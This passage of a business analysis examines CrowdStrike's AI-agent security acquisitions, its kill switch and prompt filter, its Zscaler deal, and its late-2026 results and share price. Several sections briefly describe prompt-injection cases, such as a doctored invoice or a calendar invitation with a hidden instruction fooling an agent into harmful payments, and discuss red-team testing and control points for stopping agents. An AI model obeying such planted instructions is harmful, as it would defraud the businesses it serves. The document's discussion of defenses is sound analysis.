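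The timing supports this explanation. Four of the purchases in the table came within two weeks in September 2025, which looks like companies reacting to one another. But large vendors can also build such tools themselves. CrowdStrike developed much of Falcon Guardian from its existing sensor. In October 2026 Cisco released Project Quarry, a language for writing rules that detect attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*). Such a rule could in principle catch an invoice agent that splits one €12,000 payment into two.

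The startups may also have trouble selling on their own. According to Forrester, security chiefs have tight budgets, and young companies struggle to meet each country's rules on where data and staff must be. They lack a large vendor's sales force. Palo Alto Networks had 75,000 customers in 2025, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*. In *Incumbents Bundling AI Security*, Sacra concludes that Promptfoo had to compete with the large vendors' customer reach as much as with rival products.

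Some startups were in a strong position when they agreed to sell, though. F5 is paying $200 million more for Zenity than its last valuation, and Fiddler had reported rapid revenue growth before its sale. Prompt Security's directory lists 113 companies founded in 2025, so founders and investors evidently still saw room for newcomers.

AI developers are adding to the pressure by offering security controls themselves. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and managing agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI works on it. Coker's October roundup also reports that the AI developer Cohere plans to buy AISLE, which finds and repairs unknown software flaws. In November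 Google Cloud announced new controls on agents, according to Pogorelec's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026).

If the manufacturer built its invoice agent on Frontier and OpenAI included the tests, the manufacturer would have less reason to pay a startup for them. This may help explain why startups are selling now, but it can't have started the run of acquisitions, because all or nearly all of the 17 purchases by security companies in Prompt Security's directory came before OpenAI announced its deal for Promptfoo.

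### What customers could lose

A customer that buys everything from one vendor depends on it more. If the same company filters an agent's prompts, controls its access and records what the agent does, a failure like CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 could stop the customer's agents and remove the evidence of why they stopped.

CrowdStrike also gains bargaining power at renewal, because moving to a competitor would be expensive once the manufacturer has years of agent records in Falcon Observe and has written its rules in Guardian. Forrester advises customers to ask whether a vendor will include AI security in an existing product or charge for it separately.

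A product may also stop improving after its maker is sold, because its engineers may leave or spend their time connecting it to the buyer's platform instead of adding features. Forrester warns that integration takes time, but expects it to go faster with these startups than with larger companies because the startups are small and have few products. F5 expects its work on Zenity to reduce its profit margins and doesn't expect margins to grow again until fiscal 2029.

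CrowdStrike's record is fairly good. It launched products based on Pangea's technology about three months after announcing that purchase, and on SGNL's about five months after, though some features came late. But it has owned none of these startups for as long as two years, so it is too early to know whether products launched quickly under a new name will still be improving two years after the purchase.

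Customers of other security companies could lose the most. Before the deal, a business that used SentinelOne on its laptops could buy Fiddler as an independent product. CrowdStrike may keep selling to such businesses, but it has little reason to make Falcon Observe work as well with a rival's software as with its own.

### When the tester also sells the protection

Red teaming depends on the tester wanting to find failures. An independent tester loses nothing by reporting that a security product missed an attack. If Dreadnode, under CrowdStrike's ownership, finds that a doctored invoice gets past Guardian's filter, CrowdStrike will have to tell a customer that its own product failed.

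A company that sells protection also has the opposite incentive, because it benefits when its tests find many problems that its products can fix. CrowdStrike would probably earn nothing from advising the manufacturer to check account numbers against its supplier database, but would earn something from recommending another Guardian feature.

Even honest staff could get misleading test results if CrowdStrike trains Guardian's filter on the attacks that Dreadnode uses. The filter might stop 990 of 1,000 doctored invoices in a test, but this would be weak evidence that it could stop a fraudster who uses a method outside Dreadnode's collection. The filter and the test would share the same gaps, which an outside tester with different attacks would be more likely to find.

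Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* raises a related concern about OpenAI's acquisition of Promptfoo. Promptfoo's tests still work with models from many developers, but companies that use models from several developers may suspect that the tests now favour OpenAI's. Sacra expects some of these companies to switch to alternatives such as Protect AI. However, Palo Alto Networks has owned Protect AI since July 2025 and sells protection alongside its tests. Protect AI may be neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has the same conflict of interest as Dreadnode when it tests a system that its owner protects.

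So far this argument rests on incentives, because none of these accounts describes a tester that changed or hid a result after an acquisition. As an independent company, Dreadnode published detailed studies that explained its methods. CrowdStrike was far less open about how it tested its SafeMind models. If Dreadnode starts disclosing as little, outsiders will find its results harder to check, even if every customer gets an honest report.

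The manufacturer can protect itself by buying its tests and its protection from different companies. It could also run the open-source part of Dreadnode's software with its own doctored invoices. Both options take extra work, which a small company may not have the staff to do.

### The buyers' reply

Buyers argue that separate products leave gaps. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, wrote of "the seams between them, where attackers live" (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). His example is a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction. Zenity's software has information about what the agent is supposed to do, but can block actions only where other companies' platforms allow it. F5's software can block the traffic, but lacks that information. Anand says the two together could block the instruction and let the agent continue its work.

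The same argument applies to testing. If Dreadnode finds that a certain kind of invoice fools the agent, CrowdStrike can add it to Guardian's filter without waiting for two companies to agree on how to share the data. A customer with a separate tester would have to report the finding to the filter's maker and hope it acted.

This is a good argument for connecting the products, but connected products don't always need the same owner. CrowdStrike and Zscaler had worked together for years before the merger agreement, and CrowdStrike already supports gateways from several other companies. Common ownership does remove the risk that a partner will stop cooperating or become a competitor.

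Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told Otto that customers would not have to use only CrowdStrike and that other software makers could still build tools for its platform. The manufacturer could then keep an outside tester, if CrowdStrike gives the tester enough access to find Guardian's failures and lets it publish them. Bernard also said CrowdStrike wants to be "the operating system of security", and an operating system's owner decides how well other companies' products work on it.

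## November and December 2026: the share price, the results and the progress of the deals

CrowdStrike's shares closed at $244.68 on 3 November, up 1.19 percent on the day of the launch and the two deals, then fell to $243.31 in after-hours trading. Ehsan found nothing to tie either move to the news, and the rise is too small to show much by itself. The shares had already gained almost 109 percent since January, or about 0.35 percent per trading day. An investor would have to subtract that day's moves in the wider market and in other security shares before attributing any of the rise to the announcement.

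The shares were also about 12 percent below their record close of $278.86, set on 6 October. DoNews attributes the fall to weak technology shares in October and early November, so the cause was probably not specific to CrowdStrike.

### How large the deals are for CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's market value was $250.54 billion at the close on 3 November. The reported $495 million price for Fiddler and Dreadnode is about 0.2 percent of that, and about a tenth of the $5.01 billion in cash that Ehsan says the company held.

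CrowdStrike had roughly 1.02 billion shares, so the two startups cost about 48 cents a share. If investors had considered both companies worthless, the share price should have fallen by about that much. A fall that small is hard to detect in a stock that rose $2.88 the same day, so the share price is almost no evidence of whether CrowdStrike paid too much.

The company can also replace the money quickly. In the three months to 31 October, it generated $474.4 million in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of a company filing, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). That is nearly the combined price of the two startups.

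Ehsan concludes that speed matters more than price, because CrowdStrike needs a complete set of tools for controlling agents before its rivals have one. The arithmetic supports the claim about price, but the claim about speed depends on customers choosing whichever vendor finishes first. A manufacturer that has just begun to use agents may prefer to wait and compare.

### How CrowdStrike expects to earn money from the products

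CrowdStrike sells its software in modules and wants existing customers to add more of them. It encourages this mainly through Falcon Flex, a licence under which a customer commits to spending a certain sum and can spread it over modules of its choice.

Suppose the manufacturer commits €300,000 over three years and needs €200,000 of it to protect its laptops and servers. It could spend some of the rest on Guardian for its invoice agent, and later on Falcon Observe, without negotiating a new contract each time. If it used up the €300,000 early, CrowdStrike could offer it a larger commitment.

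CrowdStrike measures its sales mainly by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its subscription contracts. In its August results, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that accounts using Flex had $2.29 billion in ARR, nearly 40 percent of the company's total and 101 percent more than a year earlier. Those accounts did not necessarily double their spending, because the figure covers everything they subscribe to and also rises when a customer moves its existing subscriptions to Flex.

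Ehsan describes each of the new pieces as another module to sell. This fits Falcon Observe better than the AI Kill Switch, which comes with Guardian, as does the gateway. The switch can therefore earn CrowdStrike money only if it leads companies to buy or keep Guardian. The free gateway may help keep customers, because a manufacturer that sends all its agents' requests through it would have to reroute them if it left CrowdStrike.

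Kurtz told CNBC that making agents safe was a huge market opportunity for CrowdStrike, DoNews reports. He had been making a similar case to investors since the summer. On an August call with analysts, he said the business had grown since Anthropic disclosed details of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, and that this growth was "not measured by meetings or calls, but measured by ARR" (annual recurring revenue), according to Alspach (2026) in *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*.

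### The results for the quarter that ended on 31 October

CrowdStrike published its next results on 23 November, before the planned date of its conference call, according to *CrowdStrike zverejnil kvartálne výsledky pred pôvodným termínom* by the Slovak news site SmartArena. The figures in the table are from secwatch.observer.

| | August to October 2026 | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
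| Revenue | $1.58 billion | Up 28% |
| Revenue from subscriptions | $1.50 billion | Up 29% |
| ARR at the end of the quarter | $6.26 billion | Up 27% |
| Net new ARR (the increase during the quarter) | $419.2 million | Up 58% |
| Net income | $24.9 million | A loss the year before |

Analysts had expected revenue of $1.53 billion and adjusted earnings of $0.31 a share, and CrowdStrike reported adjusted earnings of $0.34 a share, according to *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) from the investing site 24/7 Wall St. Adjusted earnings leave out costs such as paying staff in shares. Under standard accounting rules, the company earned only $0.02 a share.

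CrowdStrike also raised its forecast for the full fiscal year. It now expects to add 45 percent more net new ARR than in the previous year, up from the 34 percent it forecast in August.

Kurtz called this the best quarter in CrowdStrike's history, and he had said the same of the previous quarter. Net new ARR supports both statements, since it set a record in each quarter, reaching $333 million in the earlier one. These results can't show whether customers want the AI Kill Switch, because the quarter ended three days before CrowdStrike released it. They also don't include the cost of buying Fiddler and Dreadnode.

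The most relevant figure, from just after the quarter, was for Falcon Guardian, which Kurtz said "crossed $100 million in ARR in its first year", according to 24/7 Wall St. Guardian had been on sale for less than three months, so Kurtz was presumably counting from the release of Falcon AIDR in December 2025. Many of the customers behind the $100 million may have signed up for the older product.

That is still fast growth for a line of products that began with the purchase of Pangea, and it somewhat supports the idea that CrowdStrike can turn a startup's technology into sales. But the figure is only about 1.6 percent of the company's ARR. Kurtz did not divide it between the prompt filter, the monitoring of devices and the other functions, so nobody outside CrowdStrike can tell which of them customers are paying for. The remarks that 24/7 Wall St. quotes are about Guardian, Flex and the purchase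 of Zscaler, and don't mention the switch or the two startups.

Falcon Observe would not have to sell much for investors to consider the two startups worth their price. On 3 November investors valued CrowdStrike at about 40 times its ARR. At that ratio, another $12.4 million of ARR would be worth $495 million to shareholders, and CrowdStrike added that much ARR about every three days between August and October. This calculation makes the deals look better than they are, because the ratio is very high and could fall, and because Fiddler and Dreadnode also bring salaries and computing costs.

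### The market's reaction

Investors had little chance to respond to the results alone, because CrowdStrike announced the $43.9 billion Zscaler deal the same morning. CrowdStrike's shares fell 7.78 percent to $211.60 before the market opened, according to The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026). A fall of that size cuts the company's value by about $18 billion, 37 times the reported price of Fiddler and Dreadnode.

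One reason is dilution. CrowdStrike will pay for Zscaler entirely in new shares, about 190 million at the price it used to value the deal, which would leave its current shareholders with roughly 84 percent of the combined company. 24/7 Wall St. also lists the regulators' review and the difficulty of merging two large businesses as risks. Axel Rudolph, an analyst at the trading firm IG Group, considers antitrust scrutiny possible but thinks it premature to assume that regulators would try to block the deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026).

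The fall did not last. By 4 December the shares were trading near $272, according to *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

| Date | Share price | Distance below the record close |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October, close | $278.86 | Record |
| 3 November, close | $244.68 | 12.3% |
| 20 November, close (calculated from the Zscaler terms) | $229.44 | 17.7% |
| 23 November, before the market opened | $211.60 | 24.1% |
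| Early December | About $272 | About 2.5% |

CFi.CN attributes the latest rise, which at one point exceeded 8 percent, to news from re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference. CrowdStrike said there that its cloud security products had passed $1 billion in ARR, about 16 percent of its total. It also presented several upgrades, which CFi.CN says included Guardian's protection for agents and the AI Kill Switch. The switch was already a month old, so the cloud figure seems a more likely reason for investors to buy.

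### What investors hope for and worry about

The case for investing in CrowdStrike is based on growth. 24/7 Wall St. calls Guardian a second growth engine and argues that it has arrived just as companies begin to budget for agents they can't yet secure. CFi.CN reports that Wall Street analysts' consensus rating on the shares is "strong buy" and their highest price target is $350.

These opinions about the share price assume that agents will spread quickly through large companies and that those companies will buy protection from a security vendor. However, the developers of AI models have begun to offer some controls themselves. Guardian would have to grow tenfold to match what CrowdStrike now earns from cloud security.

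The doubts are partly about the share price. The shares have risen about 133 percent this year, and CFi.CN says analysts expect smaller gains from here. 24/7 Wall St. says CrowdStrike also faces pressure from SentinelOne in AI-driven endpoint security, CrowdStrike's core market.

Ehsan's main worry is that a delay would undermine the strategy. Ehsan thinks Falcon Observe and the endpoint version of the kill switch must both ship by January 2027, but CrowdStrike has set that deadline only for Falcon Observe. It has said only that the endpoint version will come "soon", so a spring release would not break a promise.

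### Where the deals and the promised features stand

CrowdStrike had signed both deals but had not completed either when Ehsan wrote on 4 November. They are due to close by 31 January 2027, eight weeks from early December. Falcon Observe is due by the same date, so a late closing would probably delay it too.

In late November, CrowdStrike's product page still did not list the ability to terminate agents on the endpoint, and CFi.CN's account of re:Invent does not mention it. CrowdStrike said at the conference that it was working with Nvidia to build CrowdStrike's technology into OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents. This might eventually give CrowdStrike another place to stop an agent, but CFi.CN describes it only as a way to improve real-time protection.

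The connection with Claude Cowork is also at an early stage. Ehsan reports that it is in beta and focuses on "visibility and detection" inside the sealed-off virtual machine where Cowork runs, so it can spot problems but not block them. Kurtz's story about customers who wouldn't deploy Anthropic's AI without CrowdStrike might lead a buyer to expect more.

No customer appears to have publicly described using the AI Kill Switch. This is unsurprising after a month, since companies rarely publicise their security failures and a new control can take a long time to set up. The evidence of demand is therefore limited to Guardian's $100 million and Kurtz's own remarks, neither of which shows that the switch has stopped a misbehaving agent at a company.

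The purchase of Zscaler could eventually fill some of the kill switch's gaps, because Zscaler's service sits between a company's users and agents and the applications they connect to. Announcing the deal, CrowdStrike said, "The endpoint is where the agent runs. The network is where it goes." In July the company said the endpoint was the only vantage point for controlling agents in real time, but it now counts two "most important control points".

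A network control could block the manufacturer's invoice agent from connecting to the payment system, even if a script was making the payments without the model. This would work only for connections that passed through Zscaler's service. It is also some way off, because CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the second half of its fiscal 2028 (August 2027 to January 2028), and regulators must approve it first.

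CrowdStrike will publish its next results in March 2027. They will cover the three months in which it released the switch and, if the deals close on time, will be the first to include Fiddler and Dreadnode.
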